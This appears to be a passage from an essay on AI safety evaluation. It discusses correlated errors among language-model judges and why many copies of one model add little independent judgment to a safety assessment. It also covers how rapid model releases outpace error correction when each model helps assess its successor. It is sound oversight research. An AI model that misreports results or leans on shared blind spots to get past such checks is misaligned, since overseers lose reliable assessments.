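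More capable models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more strongly correlated errors, as did models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of automated grader. Some of those errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who supplied the official scores.

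These studies mostly concern judgments about short answers, so the correlations could differ for research papers. The correlations also matter less when the evidence comes from outside the model. If a thousand copies rerun a thousand papers' code, the results come from running the code, so shared weights do little harm as long as the copies report the results faithfully. But if the same copies all read one safety assessment and judge whether it is convincing, they add little to the first copy's judgment. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which errors the judges share, but there may be none yet for a new kind of safety argument.

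Even with faster checks, correction has to keep up with new models. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which appeared in February and April 2026. At one release every two months, a company would release about 16 models in the 33 months that an average retraction took in the study of biomedical papers, and 36 in the six years before the supplement was refuted. Most releases are small steps, and a mistake about one model need not affect the next. But if each model helps to assess its successor, an undiscovered error could influence many later assessments. Releasing models less often would give a developer more time to correct errors, but it will not help with an error that appears only after deployment.
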